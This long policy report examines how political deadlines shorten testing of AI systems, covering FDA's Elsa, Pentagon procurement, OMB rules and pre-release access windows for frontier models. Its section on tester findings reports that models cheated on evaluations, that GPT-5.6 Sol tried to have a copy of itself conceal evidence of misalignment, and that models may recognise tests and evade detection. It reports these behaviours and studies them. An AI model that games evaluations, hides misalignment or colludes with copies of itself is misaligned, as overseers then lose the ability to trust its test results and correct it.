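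Two days after Elsa's launch, *FDA's Elsa AI tool gets mixed response from some staff* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reported that some employees found the tool accurate and helpful while others had received wrong answers. Later that month, FDA officials told a conference that they had taken steps to stop Elsa from hallucinating, or inventing facts (*FDA says Elsa can't hallucinate*, Regulatory Focus, 2025). In July, three employees told CNN that Elsa cited nonexistent studies or misrepresented real ones. One source warned, "Anything that you don't have time to double-check is unreliable" (*FDA employees say the agency's Elsa generative AI hallucinates entire studies*, Engadget). Another employee, quoted by Futurism, complained that the extra vigilance took up time.

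FDA staff also told CNN that Elsa could not open many of the documents they needed for reviews (NBC Palm Springs, 2025). In May the FDA had promised a system "integrated with FDA's internal data platforms" by 30 June. The agency may therefore have met its deadline partly by delivering less than it had announced.

Makary replied that he had not heard those specific concerns and that nobody had to use Elsa. Voluntary use limits the harm, because a reviewer who distrusts the system can ignore it. But each reviewer has to discover separately what Elsa does badly, when a test before launch could have shown all of them. Invented citations matter most when staff are looking for studies, and Makary also said that most staff were using Elsa for jobs such as finding studies and summarising meetings, according to NOTUS's *‘They Have To Figure Out If They Can Trust The Software’*.

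These complaints come from a handful of anonymous employees, and the FDA has not published a figure for how often Elsa invents a source. A rough estimate would have taken little time. If one in fifty of Elsa's answers about research cited an invented study, checking 150 answers would have a 95% chance of finding at least one. At ten minutes per answer, that would take 25 hours. The FDA launched Elsa 28 days before its deadline, so it had time for such a check, and staff may have done one without publishing it.

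The deadline may also have made an early finish something to boast about. Makary announced that Elsa was "ahead of schedule and under budget". Outsiders could verify the launch date, but they could not tell whether another four weeks of testing would have improved Elsa.

### The Pentagon's 30-day aim

On 9 January 2026 the Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, issued an AI strategy that sets a new delivery deadline each time a company releases a model (Department of War, 2026). The administration now calls the Defense Department the Department of War. Hegseth told the Pentagon's digital and AI office to arrange with vendors for staff to have the newest models "within 30 days of public release". He made this "a primary procurement criterion" for future models. A vendor that wants more time for testing therefore risks looking like a worse supplier.

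In the memo, Hegseth treats testing mostly as a source of delay. He lists "test and evaluation and certification" among the areas where the department must "eliminate blockers". The list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which suggests that he saw testing as one of those policies, although the testing item alone could mean making tests easier to carry out. In a speech reported in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, he called such barriers "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences".

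The memo also created a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and has "authority to waive non-statutory requirements". The board can waive a test that exists only in Pentagon policy, but not one required by law, such as the operational tests of major weapons. The memo does not require the board to publish its waivers.

Hegseth's stated reason was that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." He accepted those risks in writing and under his own name, but for systems that nobody had yet tested or, in many cases, built. The head of CMS, who signed for HealthCare.gov's untested security controls, accepted the risks of only one website.

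One reasonable argument for hurrying is that if testing takes four months and a better model comes out every three, staff will always be using an outdated model, which may make more mistakes than the new one. Hegseth wanted to learn from use instead, with feedback from operators "within days not years", and he asked for criteria for "robust experimentation". That could work well for software that drafts travel forms, but the same memo also covers AI agents for everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", where the first sign of a fault could be a strike on the wrong target.

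The monthly reports Hegseth ordered focus on speed. The AI office must measure "deployment velocity" for the main projects and rank others by "speed and impact". It had 90 days to produce benchmarks for "model objectivity", by which he meant freedom from ideological tuning. He set no date for a benchmark of accuracy or reliability. A manager who skips a week of testing will immediately score better on speed, and any resulting errors may never appear in the report.

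The Pentagon has moved more slowly than the memo demanded. Its AI portal, GenAI.mil, opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini, and officials said that other companies' models would soon follow. In June 2026, ChatGPT was expected to be the next addition, in early July (Kelley and Konkel, 2026, *OpenAI’s ChatGPT to debut on GenAI.mil in ‘early July’*). It arrived on 31 August, "after months of security testing" (Tucker, 2026, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*), so the Pentagon had evidently not waived every check that took more than 30 days.

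Adding a new vendor probably takes longer than updating a model from a vendor already on the portal, so this delay does not show that the 30-day aim is impossible. Vincent (2026) reports in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that ChatGPT and Grok joined on the same day and that both are cleared to handle sensitive but unclassified data. That clearance concerns data protection, so a cleared model can still give wrong answers.

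A fourth model, Anthropic's Claude, is missing for reasons unrelated to testing. Anthropic wanted a contract that barred using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or with lethal autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon insisted on terms that allowed any lawful use. The Pentagon then declared the company a supply-chain risk, a designation that a federal judge found "illegal and baseless" in August.

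By September, more than two million people were using the portal in a single week, according to *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026). Even if each person used it only once, a fault that appears once in 10,000 uses would have affected about 200 people that week. The Pentagon's top AI official rejected calls to slow AI development, describing a slowdown as "unilateral disarmament".

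An article in War on the Rocks argues that many of the barriers should have been removed long ago, but questions whether the Pentagon can "evaluate what it deploys before it deploys it". *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) reports that Congress has given part of that job to a new committee of senior officials, who must write policy on evaluating AI. Meanwhile, the Pentagon's test office was still recovering from the staff cuts of 2025.

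### A date by which testing must exist

The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) has used deadlines to make agencies test AI systems. OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (March 2024) gave agencies until 1 December 2024 to adopt safeguards for AI that could affect people's rights or safety, or stop using it. Agencies had to test each system under conditions as close as possible to real use and have someone who had not worked on it review the results. If the results did not show that the system would bring the expected benefits with its risks sufficiently reduced, the agency was not supposed to use it.

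A team that runs out of time before a delivery date can still launch by cutting the test, but an agency that misses the deadline in OMB's rule is supposed to stop using the system.

The rule had two exceptions. An agency's chief AI officer could waive a requirement in writing if meeting it would increase overall risk or seriously obstruct critical work. An agency could also ask OMB for a nonrenewable extension of up to one year.

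By 16 December 2024, agencies had identified 227 AI uses that fell under the rule, and 206 of them (91%) had received extensions, according to the federal Chief Information Officers Council's *Executive Order 13960 AI Use Case Inventories Reference*. That share applies only to the December count, because later percentages imply that the full 2024 inventory contained about 340 such uses.

Agencies needed an extension if a system lacked even one safeguard, so a system with an extension could still have been tested. The council's *AI in Action* reports that agencies had finished impact assessments for more than 80% of these uses and independent evaluations for more than 70%. If those percentages refer to the same 227 uses, at most 113 lacked an assessment or an evaluation, so at least 93 extensions must have covered other safeguards.

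When deciding on extensions, OMB considered whether switching a system off would interrupt a critical service. This criterion is sensible, but it favours agencies that already depend on an untested system. Canadian officials were in a similar position after cutting their pay advisers before Phoenix was ready, because going back had become too costly.

The new administration replaced the rule on 3 April 2025, before the extensions ran out, and *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025) gave agencies another 365 days. The new deadline of 3 April 2026 was 16 months after the original one and four months after the last extension would have expired. Because the rule was replaced first, OMB's promise not to renew the extensions was never tested.

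Moving a deadline can reward delay. An agency that paid for independent reviews in 2024 gained little over one that waited, and both may now expect the next date to move too. But a new administration had changed which systems the rule covered, and suddenly shutting systems down could have hurt people who relied on them. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, also points out that many of the safeguards carried over, so agencies had in effect been preparing since March 2024.

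The 2025 memo applies to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Small, short pilots are exempt if the chief AI officer certifies them. Agencies must still test systems before deployment and stop using any whose risks they can't adequately reduce. But the testing section no longer calls for results that demonstrate the expected benefits.

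Someone must also sign to accept the remaining risk after seeing an independent reviewer's comments. Keeping those comments separate from the signature avoids the confusion that arose at HealthCare.gov over the security chief's signature. Neither memo sets a required number of test runs or a passing score, so an agency could meet the deadline with a very shallow test.

### What agencies did in April 2026

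For FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, reporters asked 28 agencies what they had done by the new deadline and checked their published inventories. Some of the results were as follows:

| Agency | Reported or changed around the deadline |
|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Completed the entries on safeguards for 90 deployed uses; retired four others or moved them back to development |
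| Labor | Reported one compliant high-impact use; said it had paused or ended any that fell short |
| NASA | Said its one high-impact use had safeguards, but listed monitoring and independent review as unfinished |
| State | Retired one pilot; gave no information on appeals for its other two uses |
| Energy | Relabelled two deployed uses as not high-impact |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Relabelled one use; had not met all the requirements for another |
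| Homeland Security, Justice, Health, Commerce, Transportation | Published no update |

The four systems at Veterans Affairs, which made up about 4% of the department's deployed high-impact uses, are the clearest sign that a testing deadline can take AI out of use. Any that went back to development now have more time for testing, which is how the rule should work.

The Energy Department's relabelling is harder to judge. Both uses were versions of Microsoft's Copilot, an office assistant, and it is plausible that nobody based important decisions on them. An agency checking its list before a deadline will also find honest mistakes. But the new label exempted the systems from the safeguards, and the department did not answer FedScoop's questions about the change.

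Homeland Security's silence matters more because its agents use a face-recognition app, Mobile Fortify, in law enforcement. The department had been working with limited staff for more than 50 days during a partial government shutdown, but Darrell West of the Brookings Institution did not accept this as an excuse because agencies had known about the deadline for a year.

An agency that misses this deadline loses the system, but it largely decides for itself whether the rule applies and whether it has complied.

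Few agencies used waivers. FedScoop gives the example of a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory, for which the Energy Department waived the independent review even though it did not class the tool as high-impact. The small number of waivers could mean that agencies were meeting the requirements, but a waiver also takes more work than deciding that a system is not high-impact. For a waiver, the chief AI officer has to assess the particular system's risks, report to OMB within 30 days and certify the waiver again every year. An official who decides that a system on OMB's list of presumed high-impact uses is not high-impact only has to notify the chief AI officer in writing.

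The government-wide inventory, released later that month, contained 3,611 uses, according to GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports that 12% were high-impact, compared with about 16% in the equivalent categories a year earlier. Agencies had decided that another 110 uses, though presumed high-impact, did not qualify, often because the AI was not the "principal basis" for a decision. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, told FedScoop that when an AI system advises a person, it can be very hard to determine whether the AI is the principal basis. She thought it would be much easier to ask whether the AI was part of the decision at all.

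AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory* counts what agencies reported about testing their 445 high-impact uses:

| Testing before deployment | Uses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Established | 45 | 10% |
| In progress | 82 | 18% |
| Not stated | 318 | 71% |

These figures come from the agencies' own unaudited entries, and a blank does not mean that an agency skipped the test. Many of the systems were also not yet in use. Veterans Affairs listed 215 high-impact uses in the inventory, but only about 90 were in operation, so roughly 125 of its entries could be blank without breaking the rule.

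The department's 90 completed entries should be read with caution, because an agency can fill in every entry on time without having finished the work it describes. Only 45 uses across the whole government had established testing, so at least half of the department's 90 deployed uses must have had testing that was still in progress or not stated, unless the inventory predates the department's update. Friedler also found that the department had published more about its precautions in 2024 than in 2025, although it may still be taking them.

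### What testers would have done with more time

Orders, announcements and inventories are good evidence of what officials demanded and what agencies chose to disclose. They seldom include the test plan that existed before the order, so outsiders can't tell which tests agencies dropped to meet the deadline. At the FDA, a later deadline might have changed nothing, since the agency didn't use all the time it had. ChatGPT reached the Pentagon's portal almost two months after its expected date, but the public doesn't know what testers found in that time or whether they fixed any problems. The Pentagon is also exempt from the government-wide inventory, so the public can't look up its testing there.

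Researchers could learn more from the extensions that OMB granted in 2024, which gave agencies more time for 206 known systems. They could follow each system to April 2026 and count how many received the missing safeguards, were shut down or were relabeled. Uses that met the first deadline would provide a rough comparison, though they were probably easier to test. The main obstacle is that some agencies have not kept the same identification number for each use from year to year, as they are supposed to, so a system whose name has changed may be impossible to trace.

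## How much time outside testers get with frontier AI models

Those orders concerned AI that agencies run themselves. With a frontier model, the government is an outside tester, like METR, a non-profit that studies whether AI models could escape human control. The developer usually decides whether outside testers get access to a model before release, and for how long.

### The order of 2 June 2026

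The White House order gave the Treasury and the two main federal agencies for computer security 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring AI models' "advanced cyber capabilities". They had the same deadline to design a voluntary framework for access to models before release. The director of one of those agencies, the National Security Agency (NSA), decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

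Under the executive order, the developer of a covered model may give the government access "for a period of up to 30 days" before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". These partners are organisations, such as operators of critical infrastructure, that get the model early so they can strengthen their defences. Some news reports, including Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026), instead describe the 30 days as coming before public release. If the partners have the model for a month before its public release, the government could receive it two months before the public does. The order does not say whether government testers may keep working during that second month.

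The order sets no minimum access period, so a developer can take part by handing over a model for only a week, or hand over nothing without breaking any rule. Engadget's *Trump signs scaled-back AI cybersecurity order* therefore says that the government will have 30 days "at best". It is also unclear whether the time the NSA takes to decide if a model is covered counts toward the 30 days. If it does, a ten-day decision would leave twenty days for everything else.

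The framework covers only models with advanced cyber abilities. It would not cover a model that could help someone make a dangerous biological virus but was not unusually good at hacking. The order also gives the government no power over the release itself. It states that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This means that agencies cannot base a licence on this section, but Congress could still create one, so the wording is narrower than the ban Defense One describes.

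The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the framework could leave gaps if major developers decline to join, the definition of a covered model is too narrow, or the review is too short to identify the risks.

Before this order, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the testing institute within NIST, was already examining leading models by agreement with their developers. According to the Congressional Research Service, earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI gave NIST access to major new models before and after release, but did not provide for public transparency about the tests. Agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026. The order does not mention CAISI or these agreements, so a developer could presumably still give the institute more than 30 days.

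### From 90 days to 30

On 20 May 2026, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that a draft of the order asked developers to share models with the government "at least 90 days before public release". President Trump was due to sign it the next day but called off the ceremony a few hours beforehand. He had spoken with Elon Musk of xAI, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had been his AI adviser until March, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026). Trump told reporters that he did not want to get in the way of the United States' lead over China.

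Trump signed the shorter version on 2 June. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) credits Sacks with securing the 30-day window and reports that he kept the framework voluntary when others wanted it mandatory. Sacks and Ryan Baasch, a White House economic official, had pushed for the clause on licensing. Some people in the industry wanted even less time, and Engadget mentions a reported request for 14 days, but PBS notes that others had expected more than 30.

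The developers did not all agree. Semafor reported that OpenAI supported the order that Trump declined to sign, and Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had indicated they favoured voluntary vetting. These reports do not establish that either company wanted a 90-day window, since a company can support a policy but dislike the length of its window.

Most of this account comes from unnamed sources, some of whom were probably involved in the dispute. Several outlets agree on Sacks's role in stopping the first version, but his part in choosing the number 30 rests on a single anonymous source. The reports also disagree about the draft's window, which Axios described as "at least" 90 days and then, a day later, as "up to 90 days". If "at least" was right, the final order turned a minimum into a maximum, which is a bigger change than the cut from 90 days to 30, but if "up to" was right,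 the draft never guaranteed the government a minimum.

The reported objections were about regulation and competition with China, not how many days a cyber test takes. The 30-day limit therefore fits the definition of a political deadline, even though the arrangement is voluntary.

### A framework finished on time and kept secret

The framework was due on 1 August. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the White House met this deadline but would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. An official told CBS News only that the White House would discuss it with industry partners the next day (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). As with Elsa at the FDA, outsiders could confirm that the deadline was met but had no way to judge the work.

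In early September, a coalition of groups from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that the companies that had read it were large and that open-source developers had largely missed the preview. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News. The non-profit Protect Democracy had sued under the freedom of information law, and the government responded with 132 pages. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found that officials had blacked out nearly everything of interest. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the government later declined to produce key documents despite a September agreement with the group.

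Keeping the test questions secret makes sense, because a developer could train a model to pass them and an attacker could learn from them what the government considers possible. But the government could publish how many days testers get, whether they see the final version, and what happens if they need longer, without revealing any test.

Secrecy also makes it hard to tell how voluntary the arrangement is. In July, *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The Congressional Research Service says the administration had also required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber abilities. A government that can do this may be able to get more than 30 days when it wants them, whatever the order provides, but testers cannot plan around extra time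 that depends on political pressure in each case. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Engadget that an opaque procedure could also let an administration use security as a pretext for blocking a model it disliked.

### American testers first

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that grew out of a 2023 international summit, also tests frontier models, mostly from American companies, before release. In May 2026, while the draft order still proposed 90 days, an industry source asked Axios whether sharing a model early with the US government would stop companies from giving it to allied governments for their own tests.

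In late September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the UK AI Security Institute until American officials had reviewed them. *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) says the aim was to ensure that US systems were secure before partners received them. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, gives a blunter explanation, "because they're American companies". According to the Russian newspaper Kommersant (2026), Anthropic then limited the institute's access to its new model, Claude Mythos 5.1. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reports that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

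A rule about which government tests first can shorten a test as much as a deadline can. Suppose a developer finishes a model 35 days before its planned release, and American testers take 30 of those days. The British institute has 35 days if both governments can test at once, but only five if it has to wait for the Americans to finish. The White House had reason for concern, since a model that can find security holes in American systems is more dangerous when more people have access to it. But if the second team has to wait, the developer loses most of the benefit of having one, which is that it might try attacks the first team did not think of.

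On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had withdrawn the request. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) carried Reuters' account of that report the next day. Representatives of Trump and the two companies had not yet commented. The reversal lets developers share models with the British institute early but does not require them to, so its testers' access again depends on each company, as it did in the summer.

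### How long the tests have lasted

Some developers and testers publish testing dates. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, collects many of them, and the testers' own reports add details. METR's reports on GPT-4.5, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max describe what OpenAI gave its testers to work with. SecureBio, the tester in the last row of the table, specialises in biological risks.

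| Model and release | Tester | Time | Version, access and limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | Most of the work in one week | METR lists the evaluation under 4 April, after the release |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | Access one week before release | Earlier version; some technical information and some of OpenAI's own test results; "preliminary" tests |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Access four weeks before release | First version on 10 July; OpenAI answered a checklist; no assessment of alignment or misuse |
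| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | Access seven days before release | Another source puts the testing at under a week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks | Records of the model's reasoning; METR relied partly on OpenAI's statements |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | Eight days | Two versions from before the release; biology only |

The longest of these testing periods was 28 days, and the typical one was between one and two weeks. METR's time with OpenAI's models rose from one week to four and then fell to two during 2025, so there is no steady trend.

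All six tests took place before the June 2026 order, so the companies' launch plans limited them, not a political deadline. A government team that got the order's full 30 days would have slightly more time than any tester in the table, so the 30-day limit would not have shortened any of these tests. Under the 90-day draft, the team could have had more than three times as much time as METR had with GPT-5. The greater risk is that a developer offers only a week of testing and accurately describes it as within the government's framework.

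At the 2,000 runs a day assumed in the earlier example, a fault that occurs once in 10,000 runs would have a 75% chance of appearing at least once in seven days and a 99.6% chance in 28. But the figures in the table measure different periods. The GPT-5 figure counts from first access to release, while the GPT-5.5 figure covers only the dates on which SecureBio ran its tests. The table also doesn't show how many people or computers each tester used.

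A testing window that ends on launch day also leaves no time to act on the results. METR reached preliminary findings on GPT-5 on 1 August, and OpenAI released the model on 7 August. Six days is enough to restrict a feature or postpone a launch, but too short for the three-day repair and five-day retest in the earlier example. METR had its first version of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on 4 November and gave preliminary findings on 14 November, so testers had ten days before they had to draw conclusions, although the whole evaluation took two weeks.

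How much outside testers learn depends on which version they get as well as how long they have it. When the British institute tested Anthropic's Mythos Preview, it found that the final version differed substantially in ability from the early one it had first reviewed. A tester may learn more about the product from one week with the final version than from three weeks with only an early one.

These cases are not a random sample, because they come from developers that let outsiders in and allowed them to publish. Brundage and colleagues explain that access usually depends on individual contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that developers can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of a test. Some contributors to that paper belong to METR or to Apollo Research, another organisation that tests frontier models. They would benefit from longer access, but they also know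 these contracts at first hand.

Some developers give outside testers no time before release. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* marks its evaluations of the Chinese models DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as having had "no company involvement". METR does such tests after release. Both models are open-weight, so anyone could already download them by the time METR had a result.

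### What the testers could not establish

METR limited its GPT-5 evaluation to a few ways a model could cause a catastrophe by acting on its own. It did not assess the model's alignment, its persuasive abilities or its usefulness to someone making a biological or chemical weapon. In its report, METR does not attribute this scope to having only four weeks, and it might have chosen the same scope with eight. Still, people who know only that METR tested GPT-5 before release could assume the evaluation covered much more.

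Within that scope, the work went deeper than it had with GPT-4.5. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes the GPT-5 evaluation as "a big step forward". An AI system read through GPT-5's reasoning, caught many cases of cheating, and helped METR conclude that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. OpenAI's answers to a new checklist made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading. Six months earlier, with one week and an early version of GPT-4.5, METR had run only preliminary tests. The extra three weeks probably helped, but OpenAI also supplied more information and the methods had improved, so the comparison doesn't show how much difference the extra time made.

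After evaluating GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR concluded that further development would pose a low risk if existing trends continued. It could not rule out a sharp break in those trends, such as one caused by a new algorithm or a very large increase in computing power. No amount of time with the current model would have ruled that out, because it depends on what OpenAI does next. METR's conclusion also relied partly on what OpenAI told it about the model's training and expected abilities. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for AI audits and place the best current practice at the lowest, where outsiders still depend heavily on what the company tells them.

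METR reported on GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. OpenAI had monitored the model's behavior inside the company and shared the resulting incidents with METR, including some in which the model had tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR also saw the model reason about being in a test. METR (2026) therefore warns that a later model with far fewer incidents might be more worrying, because it could have learned to avoid detection. METR says checking this is "impossible" in a traditional evaluation before release, since it requires deep access to the company's internal systems.

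If METR is right, extending a testing window from 30 days to 90 would do little to answer this question unless testers also got deeper access. But time and access are hard to separate in practice, because a tester with deep access has far more to read, including training records and months of internal incidents, and could not make good use of it in a week.

### The case for short windows

One argument for a short window is that testing can begin before the model is finished. SecureBio worked on two versions of GPT-5.5 before its release, and METR had its first version of GPT-5 four weeks before release. A tester can use an early version to set up tools, find the model's weak points and decide which tests to repeat, then spend a week with the final version mostly testing what has changed. This works only if the tester gets that week. The gap between the two versions of Mythos Preview shows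 that results from one version may not hold for the next.

Automation also lets testers do more in a day. Having an AI system search GPT-5's reasoning for signs of cheating took far less time than reading it by hand would have. As models improve, they should speed up this work further, so a time limit that was too short in 2025 may be long enough later. But more capable models can also do longer and more varied tasks, which gives testers more to check. METR expects its approach to need considerable further work as models "become rapidly more capable".

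A developer can also keep monitoring a model after release. OpenAI's monitoring of GPT-5.6 Sol inside the company uncovered behaviour that a short outside test could easily have missed, and a company that runs a model on its own computers can also monitor how customers use it. Judging by the models of learning from use, monitoring after release is better suited to frequent, reversible faults than to the risk of a model breaking into computer networks.

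When a model can find security holes, each extra day of government testing delays its use in defending banks, hospitals and utilities. Delays can also harm businesses. The law firm Fenwick warns clients in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* that even a 30-day review could delay new abilities and hurt companies that compete by adopting them early. PBS suggests that a longer period might have seemed too burdensome in such a fast-moving industry.

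The argument about defence is good, but it applies more to one stage of the release than the other. Suppose a developer plans 30 days with the government, then 30 days with trusted partners, then public release on day 60. Cutting the government stage to ten days while keeping the public release date would give hospitals and banks 50 days instead of 30 to find and repair their weaknesses. Cutting the partner stage would leave more weaknesses unrepaired when attackers get the model. Jain told Engadget that there is "a lot of sense" in letting infrastructure operators find and repair weaknesses before such abilities become widely available. A supporter of cyber defence could therefore want a short first stage and a long second one, with government testing continuing through both.

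That arrangement would also address much of the complaint about 30 days, but it depends on the developer delaying public release until the second stage ends, which the order does not require.

### Window length and later incidents

No study appears to have compared the problems found after release in models that had short test windows with those in models that had long ones. The table can't be used for that comparison because it has only six models and the testers looked for different things.

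A larger table could also mislead, because developers and governments are likely to spend longer testing the models that worry them most. Anthropic limited the release of Mythos because of its hacking ability, and a model like that could cause more trouble than an ordinary chatbot even after excellent testing. A simple comparison might then find more incidents after longer testing and make testing look harmful. Researchers would have to compare models of similar ability, which would leave fewer models to study.

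There are not yet enough frontier models with published test dates to show whether short testing windows lead to more serious incidents. If 20% of models with long windows later had a serious incident and short windows doubled this to 40%, a study would need about 80 models in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting even that large a difference. By the time there were enough models, the early ones would be badly out of date.

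Researchers could get useful evidence sooner by counting faults instead of incidents. A tester with 30 days could record the day it found each serious fault. If it found nearly all of them in the first ten days, the case for a longer window would be weaker. If it was still finding them steadily on the thirtieth day, 30 days would be too short. The agencies running the American framework could keep such a record for every covered model and publish the dates without describing the faults.

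## Safeguards that protect the test

A record of when testers find each fault would help governments decide how long to allow for testing, but it would take years to build. Officials who already face a fixed date can protect testing in seven other ways. Most of the evidence for these safeguards comes from drug reviews, weapons and government websites, and no study appears to have compared AI tests that use any of them with tests that don't.

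### Cut functions or users instead of tests

An agency that can't move its launch date can launch a smaller system. Suppose a website has twelve features, any two of which might interfere with each other, so testers have 66 pairs to check. Dropping four features leaves 28 pairs, so cutting a third of the features removes more than half of this work. Launching to fewer people limits the harm from whatever the testers missed, though it doesn't shorten the testing.

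CMS made such cuts too late to help HealthCare.gov's first launch but early enough to help its second. The second launch was also easier, though, because a working site already existed.

Managers can defeat this safeguard by cutting tests along with functions. The Phoenix executives removed or postponed more than 100 functions and still cancelled the pilot. Managers can also switch on the missing functions soon after launch without testing them. The agency therefore has to use the time it saves for testing and give each postponed function its own test before switching it on.

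A developer can't remove one dangerous ability from a general-purpose model as easily as CMS removed a browsing tool, but it can withhold internet access or the means to run code. An agency can also restrict the tasks for which its staff use the model. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, want each finding to cover only the version, uses and operating conditions that the evaluators examined. They point out that an organisation might use the same model to draft emails and to screen job applicants, and that only the screening may need independent evaluation. An agency with a June deadline could launch the email tool in June and hold back the screening tool until its tests are complete. A developer can't limit an open-weight release by withholding tools, because users can add their own.

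### Fix the exit criteria before the clock starts

A team that decides in advance what counts as a pass can't so easily decide on the last day that whatever it has is good enough. The US weapons test office reviews test plans before the tests begin. By contrast, the test plans for HealthCare.gov's core system had no detailed exit criteria.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI assessment with no scheduled end. The evaluators would stop when they had completed a specified set of tests, or had enough evidence to answer each question with an agreed level of confidence. A maximum length could keep the work from going on too long. The drawbacks are that nobody can predict the cost and the two sides may disagree about whether the evidence is sufficient. When a political date rules out an extension, the stopping criteria are still useful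 because they show which questions the evaluators had not answered when time ran out.

There is little evidence that written criteria prevent failures. HealthCare.gov recovered even though most of its later test plans still lacked written criteria. But users could see when the website was down. Criteria probably matter more for a system whose errors are hard to notice, because its users are less likely to discover that the test was too weak.

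A team can also meet a strict criterion by repeating the test. If a system must complete 3,000 runs without a failure, one that fails on average once in 1,000 runs has a 5% chance of passing. If the team runs the test five times without repairing anything and reports only the best result, the chance rises to more than 20%. The criteria therefore have to limit the number of attempts and require the team to report all of them.

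For an AI model, the criteria would also have to specify how many times to run the tests, how much effort to put into trying to elicit the model's capabilities, and what to do if a result is inconclusive. For example, the developer could agree in advance to keep the model's internet access switched off if testers have not finished testing the model with it.

### Start the clock on delivery, and stop it for major changes

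If the testing period starts when the system arrives, late delivery does not shorten it. In the earlier example, where the model arrived twelve days late, testing would have ended twelve days later than planned.

The FDA's review clock works partly in this way, with a filing check at the start and a three-month extension for major new material. Approvals peak again three months after the original deadline, which suggests that the extension postpones the last-minute rush without ending it. The Harvard studies did not separate those late approvals from the rest, so they don't show whether the extra time made the drugs safer.

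A company can weaken the rule by pressing for a shorter check at the start, as Eli Lilly did with its obesity pill, or by describing a major change as a minor one. The rule can also discourage repairs, since a developer who finds a fault on day 25 may leave it alone if fixing it would restart a 30-day clock. An extension that covers only the tests affected by the repair would give the developer less reason to leave the fault unfixed.

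For AI, someone would have to define what counts as a complete delivery. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) lists the information that outside testers should get even at the lowest level of access, including the developer's standing instructions to the model, the tools the model can use, its safeguards, the risky subjects in its training data, and some account of the developer's own tests. The clock could start when the testers have this information and the final model. A digital fingerprint of the model's files would let them check later that the developer had released the same version.

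Charnock and colleagues' paper on embedded assessments lists events that could make an earlier assessment out of date, including a major increase in ability, more computing time, new tools, and changes to monitoring or permissions. The list suggests which changes should pause the countdown to a deadline. Many of these changes are visible only inside the company, so testers would depend on the developer to report them promptly.

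This safeguard suits review periods and access windows, which start at a submission or end at a release. A delivery date set by law does not move when the system arrives late, unless the law ties the date to the system's arrival.

### Guarantee a minimum testing time

In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues proposed minimum times for outside tests of dangerous abilities, as part of three levels of access:

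| Level | Access to the model | Time | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Questions and answers, the model's reasoning, and versions without safeguards | At least 20 business days | Minor updates or low-risk models |
| 2 | Also retraining the model on the testers' own data and seeing the probabilities behind its answers | At least 20 business days | Large increases in ability |
| 3 | Also full access to the model's internal workings | More than 20 business days | Very large increases in ability, or releases that depend on the results |

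The European Union's code of practice treats 20 business days, or four weeks, as appropriate for most risks and test methods. According to Charnock and colleagues, testers with one to three weeks can try basic prompts, known attacks and public benchmarks, which usually reveal only obvious weaknesses. They seldom have time to design new tests, build tools suited to the model, or rerun tests that went wrong. The most thorough level of testing needs longer because its methods are more experimental and testers have much more information to study.

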